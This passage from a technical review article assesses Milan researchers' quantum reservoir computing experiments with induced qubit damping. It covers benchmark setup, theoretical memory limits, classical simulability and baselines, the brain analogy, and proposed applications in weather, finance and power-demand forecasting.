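| NARMA constants a, b, c, d | 0.4, 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.05, 1.5, 0.1 |
| Squared error divided by | sum of squared targets | squared deviations from the target's mean |
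| Run without the damping under test | noiseless simulation | same processor |

The constants considerably affect the task's difficulty because they determine how long a small disturbance to the target lasts. For NARMA-8 in its usual form, the disturbance eventually shrinks by about 10% per step with the Brisbane constants and about 30% with the Torino constants. Inputs therefore matter for longer in the Brisbane version, which makes it harder. Some of the apparent progress on longer NARMA tasks may come from this change in constants.

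The comparison with Kubota and colleagues' *Quantum Noise-Induced Reservoir Computing* is even less direct. The paper's NARMA-2 results come from simulated reservoirs, although Ricci and colleagues cite it among earlier experiments with reasonable results for that task. On hardware, Kubota and colleagues measured processing capacity with random inputs.

To show an advantage over intrinsic noise, the team would need to run the slowed circuit and the induced-damping circuit on the same processor, with the same inputs, readout and error formula, as Yasuda and colleagues did for their two methods. Outsiders can't determine from the published plots whether there is an advantage. Ricci and colleagues offer their code and data on reasonable request, and Monzani and colleagues offer their code on the same terms.

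## Memory limits and the comparison with classical computers

Ricci and colleagues claim that their circuit can process a sequence of any length and that it retains information from further back than earlier networks did. These are separate claims, because a circuit can run forever and still lose each input after a few steps. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the evidence for longer memory is weaker, partly because the benchmarks make memory look longer than it is.

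### Long running and long memory

The one-qubit equation shows that a qubit can respond consistently to a long series of inputs while retaining only the recent ones. With γ = 0.15, the qubit responds to its millionth input just as it did to its hundredth, because each damping step replaces what measurement removes. But each step also multiplies the remaining effect of any earlier input by at most 0.85, so less than 1% of that effect is left after 29 steps.

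According to the preprint, the circuit can in principle process arbitrarily long sequences, well beyond the coherence time of its qubits. This is plausible but less remarkable than it sounds, because measurement turns every qubit into an ordinary bit at each step, so no superposition has to last longer than one step. The longest test used a Mackey–Glass series of 2,000 values on a simulator, while the hardware runs had 80 steps.

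The hardware results up to NARMA-5 concern memory, and running the circuit for longer doesn't change how far back it can remember.

### The memory ceiling of noisy reservoirs

In *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs*, posted in October 2026, Baumann, Stein and Linnhoff-Popien ask how long any noisy quantum reservoir can retain information about past inputs. In their basic model, the reservoir has n qubits and replaces k of them at each time step with fresh ones that carry the new input. It can then apply any gates, after which depolarizing noise acts on every qubit and leaves it unchanged with probability q. The noise doesn't depend on earlier noise, and measurement results don't control later gates.

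They define the memory depth W(ε) as the smallest number of steps L with the following property. If two input histories agree on their last L values, the resulting reservoir states are at most a trace distance ε apart. For k ≥ 4, they prove that, up to rounding,

W(ε) ≤ 2^(k/(1−q)²) · ln(1/ε)

This formula does not include the total number of qubits, so a reservoir of a thousand qubits has the same upper limit as one of ten if both receive the same number of fresh qubits per step.

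The proof has three steps. First, noise limits how far the register can stay from the maximally mixed state. At q = 0.9, the limit is equivalent to about 8.5 perfectly pure qubits for each fresh qubit supplied, whatever the size of the reservoir. Second, if a difference between two states is spread thinly over all the register's possible states, noise erases a fixed fraction of it. Third, a reservoir can protect a difference only by concentrating it, for example by storing many copies of a bit, which uses up the limited purity.

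Baumann and colleagues also construct a reservoir whose memory does grow exponentially with k. It stores a bit in several copies, takes a majority vote at each step and writes the result into fresh qubits. With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, its memory lasts for more than 300 steps with five fresh qubits per step, and for more than two million with fifteen.

Ordinary reservoirs fall far short of this. In simulations with one input qubit, a standard design retained the input for 16 to 18 steps at every size from three to nine qubits, while a single idle qubit that held the input retained it for 43. Supplying more fresh qubits shortened the ordinary reservoirs' memory, because replacing a qubit erases whatever it stored.

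### Whether the ceiling applies to induced damping

The Milan circuit encodes its inputs in gates and never replaces its reservoir qubits, so k is zero. Baumann and colleagues confirm that such a reservoir retains nothing without another way to remove entropy (disorder), consistent with the theorem on unital reservoirs.

Their theorem also covers damping, which they count toward an entropy budget. Resetting one qubit adds one bit to the budget per step, and amplitude damping on n qubits adds n·log₂(1 + γ) bits. If the induced damping is treated as exact amplitude damping with γ = 0.15, it adds 0.2 bits per qubit, or 1.4 bits for seven qubits. The theorem therefore applies to the damped circuit on hardware with some depolarizing noise, but the ceiling now rises with each additional damped qubit.

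This ceiling is too high to be informative for seven qubits. At q = 0.9, the general formula puts it at more than 10^50 steps. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are too large by many orders of magnitude and that only the exponential form of the law is informative.

The paper also shows that damping can support a very long memory in a specially designed reservoir. Idle qubits cool towards state 0, and the circuit then uses them as fresh qubits for repairs. With q = 0.9 and γ = 0.3, the circuit needs 1,010 qubits to bring the chance of losing a stored bit below one in a million per step. The paper cites the Milan intrinsic-noise study as consistent with this effect, but the Milan circuit has no repair mechanism.

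A stricter limit applies to the CNOT version. Averaged over many runs, each of its steps amounts to flipping some bits at random, resetting some at random and applying CNOT gates. These all belong to a restricted class called Clifford operations. Baumann and colleagues cite a proof by Nelson, Rajakumar and Gullans that Clifford circuits with resets lose stored information under depolarizing noise after a number of layers that grows only as log n · log(n/ε). Adding qubits would therefore lengthen the CNOT version's memory very little. This version also can't repair its memory by majority vote, because that is not a Clifford operation. The other version uses Toffoli gates, which are outside this class, so the limit doesn't apply to it, but it would still need a different arrangement of gates to repair its memory.

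### Why sine waves are an easy memory test

Monzani and colleagues test memory with a product of three sine waves. Such a product equals a sum of four sine waves, which here complete 1.73, 2.49, 5.73 and 9.95 cycles in 200 steps. Two successive values are enough to determine a sine wave of known frequency, because each new value follows from the two before it:

u_t = 2 cos(ω) u_{t−1} − u_{t−2}

For four waves, eight successive values determine the entire sequence, past and future. A readout that has the last eight inputs can therefore calculate the input from 20 or 200 steps ago, even though the reservoir has stored nothing that old. Noise makes this unreliable over long delays, but over short delays even two values allow a fairly good estimate.

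The table gives the best memory scores that a linear readout could achieve using only the present input, or only the present and previous inputs. The scores for the sine input are averages over a long sequence, calculated with the formula in the preprint. The last column assumes every input is an independent random number.

| Delay in steps | Sine input, present value only | Sine input, present and previous values | Random input, present and previous values |
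|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Average, delays 1 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.1 |

A network that remembered a single past value would get an overall memory capacity of 0.73 on the sine input and 0.1 on random input. Random input is a harder test because its current value reveals nothing about earlier ones, so a network can recall an old value only if it has stored it. With random input, the scores for all delays also can't add up to more than the number of signals, so seven signals could average at most 0.7 over ten delays. The sine input has no such limit.

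Ricci and colleagues use the same product of sine waves for NARMA. The preprint doesn't clearly state the input for the memory-capacity test. It mentions 12 different input sequences, which suggests some variation, but it also describes the memory and NARMA tests as able to share one input. If the inputs were smooth waves, the reported capacities overstate how much the circuit stored. This would affect the comparison between damped and undamped circuits less, because both received the same kind of input.

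The sine input also makes NARMA easier. The target depends mainly on products of two inputs, and with this input any such product is a combination of products of the last eight values. A classical readout using those eight values and their 36 squares and products could therefore reproduce the target for any p, apart from a small effect of the target's own nonlinearity.

### What a classical comparison would need

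Neither Milan study compares its quantum circuit with a classical model, so the results can show which version of the circuit works best but not whether a quantum circuit is worth using.

A fair test would give a classical model the same data, number of signals and amount of tuning as the quantum model. One candidate is an ordinary echo state network of seven simulated nodes. Another uses the seven most recent inputs, with no reservoir. Adding the product of each pair of inputs gives 28 signals, and also adding the product of each set of three gives 63, the same numbers as in the controllable-damping study. The classical and quantum models would then have readouts with the same number of weights, fitted by the same regression.

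Ricci and colleagues searched for the best damping angle, so a fair comparison would also give the classical network a similar search over its own settings. Ideally, neither search would use the test data. The preprint describes a training set and a test set but no separate validation set, so the test data may have influenced which angle was reported as best. The effect is probably small, since there was only one number to choose.

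A classical computer can easily simulate seven qubits. The CNOT version needs a list of 128 probabilities, and updating it through 80 time steps takes about 140,000 multiplications. A phone could do this in well under a second, and the result gives the exact averages that the quantum computer can only estimate. Both studies ran their simulations on a workstation with 36 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, which is enough to store the full density matrix of about 16 qubits.

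Classical computers can easily simulate larger versions of this design because every step ends with a measurement of every qubit. The CNOT version can be simulated with random bits, and the work grows in proportion to the number of qubits. In the Toffoli version, the gates run once along a chain and only two cross any given point, so the two sides of the chain can't become strongly entangled before the next measurement. A standard method called matrix product states can therefore sample the measured bit strings one step at a time, also with work proportional to the number of qubits. Neither version could give an exponential speed advantage, however many qubits it had.

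### The July 2026 survey and its standards

Tariq and colleagues conclude in their July 2026 survey that current results do not establish a broad quantum advantage over well-matched classical reservoirs. The studies they review have mixed outcomes, even when the researchers did include a classical baseline:

- A gate-based reservoir on an IBM Heron processor did better than the recurrent network tested against it, but well-tuned classical models were stronger in some settings.
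- A simulated four-qubit reservoir predicted the movements of mobile users with lower error than the chosen classical networks. The accompanying hardware test covered only 50 points and five prediction steps.
- In a study of share prices, a conventional neural network was best at predicting the direction of movement for every company, while the quantum reservoir did better than some baselines on other measures.

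The survey distinguishes three levels of advantage. An empirical improvement is a statistically supported gain over matched baselines in one fixed test. A scaling result shows that the gain persists as the data, reservoir size, required precision and noise change, counting all resources used. A formal advantage also needs a defined family of tasks, a stated class of classical competitors and an efficient way to measure the quantum result. The Milan studies have no classical baseline, so they don't reach even the empirical level.

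Tariq and colleagues think that matching only the number of trained weights is not enough. They want researchers to state whether the models also match in input history, memory, training data, search effort and the resources needed to run them, and to report all results instead of only the best run. They single out NARMA as a benchmark whose results depend strongly on how researchers set it up. The two Milan studies, for example, use different constants and error formulas for it.

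For future tests, they recommend CogScale, a benchmark suite of 14 artificial sequence tasks. It compares seven classical architectures at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 trained parameters. Classical echo state networks do well at simple retention with few trained parameters, while newer architectures do better on tasks that require reasoning about the sequence. A quantum reservoir could be tested on the same tasks, though a fair comparison would also have to count its shots.

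### The cost in shots

Training the readout takes little computation, but collecting the data for it takes many measurements. The run on IBM Torino used 80 time steps and a reported 10,800 shots, so it needed 864,000 repetitions of the basic block and about six million reservoir-qubit measurements.

A longer memory requires more shots. If the trace of an old input shrinks by a factor of 0.85 per step, detecting it one step later takes 1/0.85² = 1.38 times as many shots, and detecting it ten steps later takes about 26 times as many. The memory-capacity formula does not reflect this requirement when a simulation uses exact averages, because a correlation can be perfect even when the signal is very faint. Baumann and colleagues therefore include measurement noise when they extend their ceiling to memory capacity.

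Larger reservoirs can make the problem worse. Baumann and colleagues note that in large random reservoirs, the outputs for different inputs can become exponentially close together. If the differences halve with each added qubit, the number of shots needed to detect them quadruples each time.

### Can damping keep larger quantum circuits useful?

Findings on larger circuits are mixed. In September 2025, The Quantum Insider's *IBM Scientists Challenge Quantum’s ‘Noise Barrier’* reported that some noise could extend quantum computations far beyond their supposed limits. The report was based on a paper by two IBM researchers, *Complexity of Local Quantum Circuits under Nonunital Noise* (Shtanko and Sharma, 2024), which proves that circuits with weak non-unital noise can run to any depth without measurements. The extra qubits and time this requires grow only slowly with the size of the computation.

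Their method uses noise to produce clean qubits. The circuit first scrambles a group of ancillas, then leaves them exposed to the noise, which pushes them slightly towards a known state. A cooling procedure concentrates these slight biases into one nearly pure qubit. The circuit swaps that qubit into the main computation, where it serves as a reset qubit for error correction. With such resets, a noisy circuit can do nearly anything a noiseless one can, so no efficient classical method is likely to simulate all such circuits.

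According to The Quantum Insider, some estimates put the tolerable error rate at about one in 100,000 operations, and the number of ancillas needed could reach the millions. The Milan circuit worked best with damping of 3% or 15% per step, which is thousands of times higher than that error rate. Shtanko and Sharma also stress that the circuits must be carefully constructed. In random circuits with non-unital noise, the difference between two starting states still disappears as the depth grows.

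For a reservoir, the IBM result supports the general idea that damping can remove the disorder that other noise adds, but it isn't evidence that an untrained circuit would gain computing power from damping. The IBM paper leaves open whether a computer could efficiently learn circuits that make good use of non-unital noise. The Milan design needs the method less because it can reset its ancillas directly. It also measures every qubit at each step, which destroys the quantum states that the IBM method is meant to protect.

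Damping can also make a circuit easier to simulate. *Efficient simulation of noisy IQP circuits with amplitude-damping noise* (Shravan, Raza and Shlosberg, April 2026) studies circuits whose gates only change the phases of bit strings. Without noise, sampling from the outputs of such circuits is widely believed to be too hard for classical computers. With a fixed amount of amplitude damping after every layer, a classical algorithm can sample from them in time that grows only polynomially with the number of qubits.

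The algorithm works because damping suppresses the parts of the density matrix that involve many ones, and the gates never create new ones. The program can therefore ignore all but a small part of the matrix. The proof applies once the circuit is deep enough, and the required depth is

d = 2(2 ln n + ln 2) / ln(1/(1 − p))

where n is the number of qubits and p the damping per layer. For 100 qubits, this is about 122 layers at 15% damping and 650 at 3%.

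The algorithm doesn't apply directly to the Milan circuit, whose rotations and CNOT gates change bit strings. It also doesn't handle a stream of inputs or measurements during the run. Shravan and colleagues agree that circuits with non-unital noise should be hard to simulate in general, so their result doesn't contradict the IBM one. They conjecture that preserving quantum information against damping requires many gates that create superpositions.

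They also mention earlier classical algorithms that estimate the averages of observables under non-unital noise. These are closer to what a reservoir needs, because its readout uses averages rather than individual samples. Fading memory may also help a classical simulator. If inputs older than 30 steps no longer matter, the simulation can begin 30 steps back, with any initial state.

These questions remain open mainly for reservoirs that keep some qubits unmeasured, such as the design with hidden memory qubits. In such reservoirs, entanglement can build up over many steps, and a large enough system might be hard to simulate on a classical computer. It would still have to beat a classical echo state network at a useful task, in a comparison that counts all the shots it needs.

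## The comparison with the brain and the proposed applications

Ricci and colleagues tested their circuit only on mathematical benchmarks, but the university's announcement compares the system to the brain and suggests practical uses for it.

In the press release from the Università degli Studi di Milano, Prati says that neurons work well even though constant disturbances tend to drown out the signals between them. He says this observation inspired earlier AI models in which noise played a key role by clearing out information that was too old. The team then applied the approach to networks of qubits.

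A device that processes a sequence has limited memory, so it has to discard old inputs to make room for new ones. Monzani and colleagues note that many recurrent networks work best when older inputs progressively lose influence, and noise can produce that effect. Suppose a bit stores an input and noise has a 10% chance of flipping the bit at each step. The correlation between the bit and the original input falls to 0.8 after one step, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten, without anyone programming the device to discard the input. If brains and quantum processors are both noisy anyway, it makes sense to look for algorithms that can use the noise.

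Noise does not always make memory fade. If a reservoir only adds each input to a running total, and noise adds a random amount at every step, the noise obscures the newest input as much as the oldest.

### Where echo state networks came from

Reservoir computing has two main origins, one in machine learning and one in neuroscience. Jaeger (2001) introduced the echo state network in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, and later tested it on a tenth-order NARMA system in *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks*. The Milan team still uses this kind of benchmark.

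In 2002, Wolfgang Maass, Thomas Natschläger and Henry Markram published the liquid state machine, a model of how circuits of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, could process a continuous stream of input. The input disturbs the circuit much as a stone disturbs water, and a trained readout converts the resulting activity into an output. According to *Echo state network* (Jaeger, 2007), the liquid state machine and the echo state network arose independently and at the same time. Some years earlier, Dean Buonomano had also trained a separate output layer on a random network of spiking neurons.

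In *Harnessing nonlinearity*, Jaeger and Haas (2004) remarked that echo state networks work in a way that other researchers had recently proposed as a learning mechanism in brains. They also reported predicting a chaotic series 2,400 times more accurately than earlier techniques. Ricci and colleagues trace reservoir computing to both echo state networks and that brain model, but call their own circuit an echo state network. The circuit has no spikes or synapses, so its link to the brain is mainly historical.

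Noise plays no necessary part in that ancestry. A common rule for updating the state h of a classical echo state network is

h_t = (1 − α)h_{t−1} + α tanh(W h_{t−1} + V x_t + b)

The programmer draws the weights W, V and b at random once and then leaves them fixed. The leak rate α sets how quickly the state changes. *Quantum Reservoir Computing for Realized Volatility Forecasting* (Li, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) gives a closely related rule for its classical reservoir, also without a noise term.

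Such a network forgets because its dynamics are contracting. Suppose two copies of a single node, with α = 0.6 and a recurrent weight of 0.9, receive the same inputs. The function tanh never increases the difference between two values, so each step leaves at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 of the difference between the copies. After 75 steps, less than 1% remains. Independent noise would only stop the copies from agreeing exactly.

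In a 2025 article on classical and quantum reservoirs, Monzani and Prati themselves give fading memory and a polynomial algebra of outputs, but not noise, as the conditions for universality.

### Noise in neurons and damping in qubits

Noise can help neurons distinguish weak signals. A neuron sends a pulse when its input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1, steady signals of 0.6 and 0.8 both produce no pulses, so the output is the same for both. Random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.2 would lift the weaker signal over the threshold about 2% of the time and the stronger one about 16%, so the pulse rate would depend on the signal. Fluctuations ten times as large would give 42% and 46%, which are harder to tell apart. Physicists call this improvement at moderate noise levels stochastic resonance.

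Prati previously co-authored *Role of Noise in Spontaneous Activity of Networks of Neurons* (Hasani, Ferrari et al., 2021), which describes background noise in the cortex as a resource that helps to synchronise pulses, speed up transmission and limit the corruption of signals. The team studied about 100 living neurons on engineered scaffolds and controlled how many pathways connected the groups of cells. They then reproduced the correlations in the cells' spontaneous activity with simulated silicon neurons, by tuning the noise and the number of synapses. This supports Prati's point that neurons can benefit from noise, but the abstract doesn't list clearing out old information as one of the benefits.

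Qubit damping resembles useful noise in neurons in some ways. It helps only at moderate strengths, and in the intrinsic-noise study it was already present in the hardware. The main difference is that damping always pushes a qubit towards state 0, though at random times, whereas people usually picture background noise as a random disturbance that pushes a signal up as often as down. Depolarizing noise is closer to that picture, and it made the simulated Milan circuit worse.

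Damping resembles the leak in a neuron more closely than it resembles the neuron's noise. Between inputs, the voltage across the cell's membrane drifts back towards a resting value. In a simple model, a fraction λ of the gap closes at each time step, even without noise, so the voltage V becomes (1 − λ)V + λV_rest. Damping changes a qubit's height h in the Bloch sphere to (1 − γ)h + γ, which is the same formula with γ in place of λ and a resting value of 1.

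Prati's comparison also leaves out the main benefit of damping, which is that it keeps the circuit responsive to new inputs. The press release mentions this elsewhere, when it says the method prevents the loss of information. "Brain-inspired" therefore fairly describes the field's history, but the brain is only a loose analogy for why the damping works.

### Which of the proposed uses have been tested?

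The press release lists four possible uses: analysing gene sequences and financial series, and forecasting the load on electricity networks and the weather. The weather forecasts could contribute to a digital twin of the Earth, a simulation kept up to date with new observations. Neither Milan study tested any of these uses. The input data came from formulas, so it contained no measurement errors, missing values or changes in the underlying system.

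Gene sequences seem the least suited of the proposed applications. DNA is a string of four chemical letters with no natural numerical order. One stretch of it can affect a gene many thousands of letters away, but an input's influence on the damped one-qubit model fades within about 30 steps. The survey by Tariq and colleagues lists weather, climate, mobility, market and power-demand data among the real series that researchers have used for prediction, but not gene sequences.

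### Weather: nine nuclear spins and the Delhi climate

The strongest of these tests on real data used quantum hardware, but not a gate-based processor. In *High-Accuracy Temporal Prediction via Experimental Quantum Reservoir Computing in Correlated Spins*, Hou, Hua and colleagues (2025) used nine atomic nuclei in a molecule of crotonic acid as the reservoir. Radio pulses rotated the nuclei by angles that represented the day's temperature and humidity in Delhi. The nuclei then interacted for 0.03 seconds before the next day's values were entered. The team used 374 days of data for washout, 600 for training and 600 for testing.

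The classical baselines were echo state networks of 500 to 10,000 nodes, with results averaged over 100 random versions of each. For temperature, the quantum reservoir of nuclei with a linear readout did about as well as a 1,000-node network and beat that network's average on longer forecasts. It outperformed the 10,000-node network only with a nonlinear readout, which did not significantly improve the classical networks. For humidity, the quantum reservoir roughly matched the largest network.

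Hou and colleagues call this the first experiment in which quantum machine learning outperformed large classical models on a real-world task. But comparing nine spins with 10,000 nodes exaggerates the difference in size. The team records the changing signal from the nuclei over time, which gave 653 readout features in its NARMA tests. If the weather test used a similar number, the fairest classical match would be a network of about 650 nodes. The largest networks also had to fit 10,000 weights per output to only 600 days of data, so they may not have been the strongest competitors. The main comparison includes no simple seasonal forecast, which would be a useful check because Delhi's temperature follows a strong yearly cycle.

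This experiment supports the idea behind the intrinsic-noise study. The nuclei lose energy naturally, and Hou and colleagues found that this loss was crucial to the reservoir's performance. They cite the Milan simulations among earlier work with similar findings. The published lifetimes of the hydrogen nuclei imply damping of about 1% per step. However, the experiment doesn't test induced damping, and it restarts the sequence for every reading, which the Milan circuit avoids. A digital twin of the Earth would also need to do far more than forecast two daily numbers for one city.

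### Finance and electricity: tests in simulation

Li and colleagues simulated a ten-qubit reservoir to forecast the volatility (how much prices move) of the S&P 500 share index. They had 815 monthly values from 1950 to 2017 and made forecasts for the last 245 months. The reservoir received the previous three months of data, including economic indicators such as inflation.

| Model | Squared error, one month ahead | Squared error, five months ahead |
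|---|---|---|
| Better quantum reservoir at one month | 0.103 | 0.166 |
| Other quantum reservoir | 0.105 | 0.156 |
| Classical reservoir with economic indicators | 0.109 | 0.167 |
| Classical reservoir without them | 0.144 | 0.153 |

In forecasts one month ahead, the best quantum model had about 5% less error than the best classical one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.296). Five months ahead, a classical reservoir of 50 nodes was the most accurate. Li and colleagues also trained 100 random quantum reservoirs and reported the best, which overstates how well a typical one performs.

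In *Scalable Quantum Reservoir Computing over Distributed Quantum Architectures*, Liliopoulos, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) used 35,064 hourly values of electricity demand in Greece. They ran everything in simulation, partly with noise models based on IBM and IonQ machines. The quantum models reduced the mean absolute error by up to 78.8% compared with classical versions of the same architecture.

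That figure is little evidence of how well the reservoir itself works. The most consistent gains came from replacing the linear readout with a nonlinear one, a second quantum circuit, while the classical baselines kept a linear readout. The comparison would have been fairer if the baselines had also used a nonlinear readout. The models also received only the last four hours of demand, so the test didn't require a long memory.

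*Late Breaking Results* (Pathak, Od and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller simulation with similar forecasts for the Moroccan city of Tetouan. Storing the readout weights with 6 or 8 bits instead of 32 kept accuracy within 1% of the original and saved at least 75% of the readout's memory.

### How much the classical baseline matters

The outcome of such comparisons can depend on how carefully researchers tune the classical model. *Quantum-Fisher-information-aware optimization yields a quantum reservoir advantage over tuned classical reservoirs* (Nguyen and Soh, 2026) examined 38 published comparisons. In 30 of them, the researchers tuned the classical model over only a small grid, did not tune it, or did not report any tuning.

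In *When Classical Baselines Are Tuned as Carefully as the Quantum Model*, Pandey (2026) tuned classical and quantum models with equal effort in simulations of up to 11 qubits. On a series that switched unpredictably between two patterns, a classical echo state network had 8.5% less error than a quantum reservoir with feedback. Pandey also took averages of products of two qubits' outcomes, which the Milan readout uses too, and added them to a classical model that already contained products of its inputs. This reduced the error by only about 2.6%. However, the data followed a quadratic formula, which favoured the classical model.

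Nguyen and Soh found a quantum advantage in their own simulations. Their reservoir, a light-filled cavity coupled to one to three atoms, forecast a Mackey–Glass series with 25% to 69% less error than the average tuned echo state network with the same number of readout weights. They optimised every setting of the quantum device, up to 44, and used exact averages without sampling error. Their result shows that a carefully designed quantum reservoir can beat a tuned classical one on a synthetic task, but their device is very different from the Milan circuit.

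The Milan team could simulate its own circuit on the 1,574 days of Delhi data with little computation. Running it on hardware would be harder, because the IBM experiments lasted 80 time steps and the washout period alone in the Delhi test was about five times as long.
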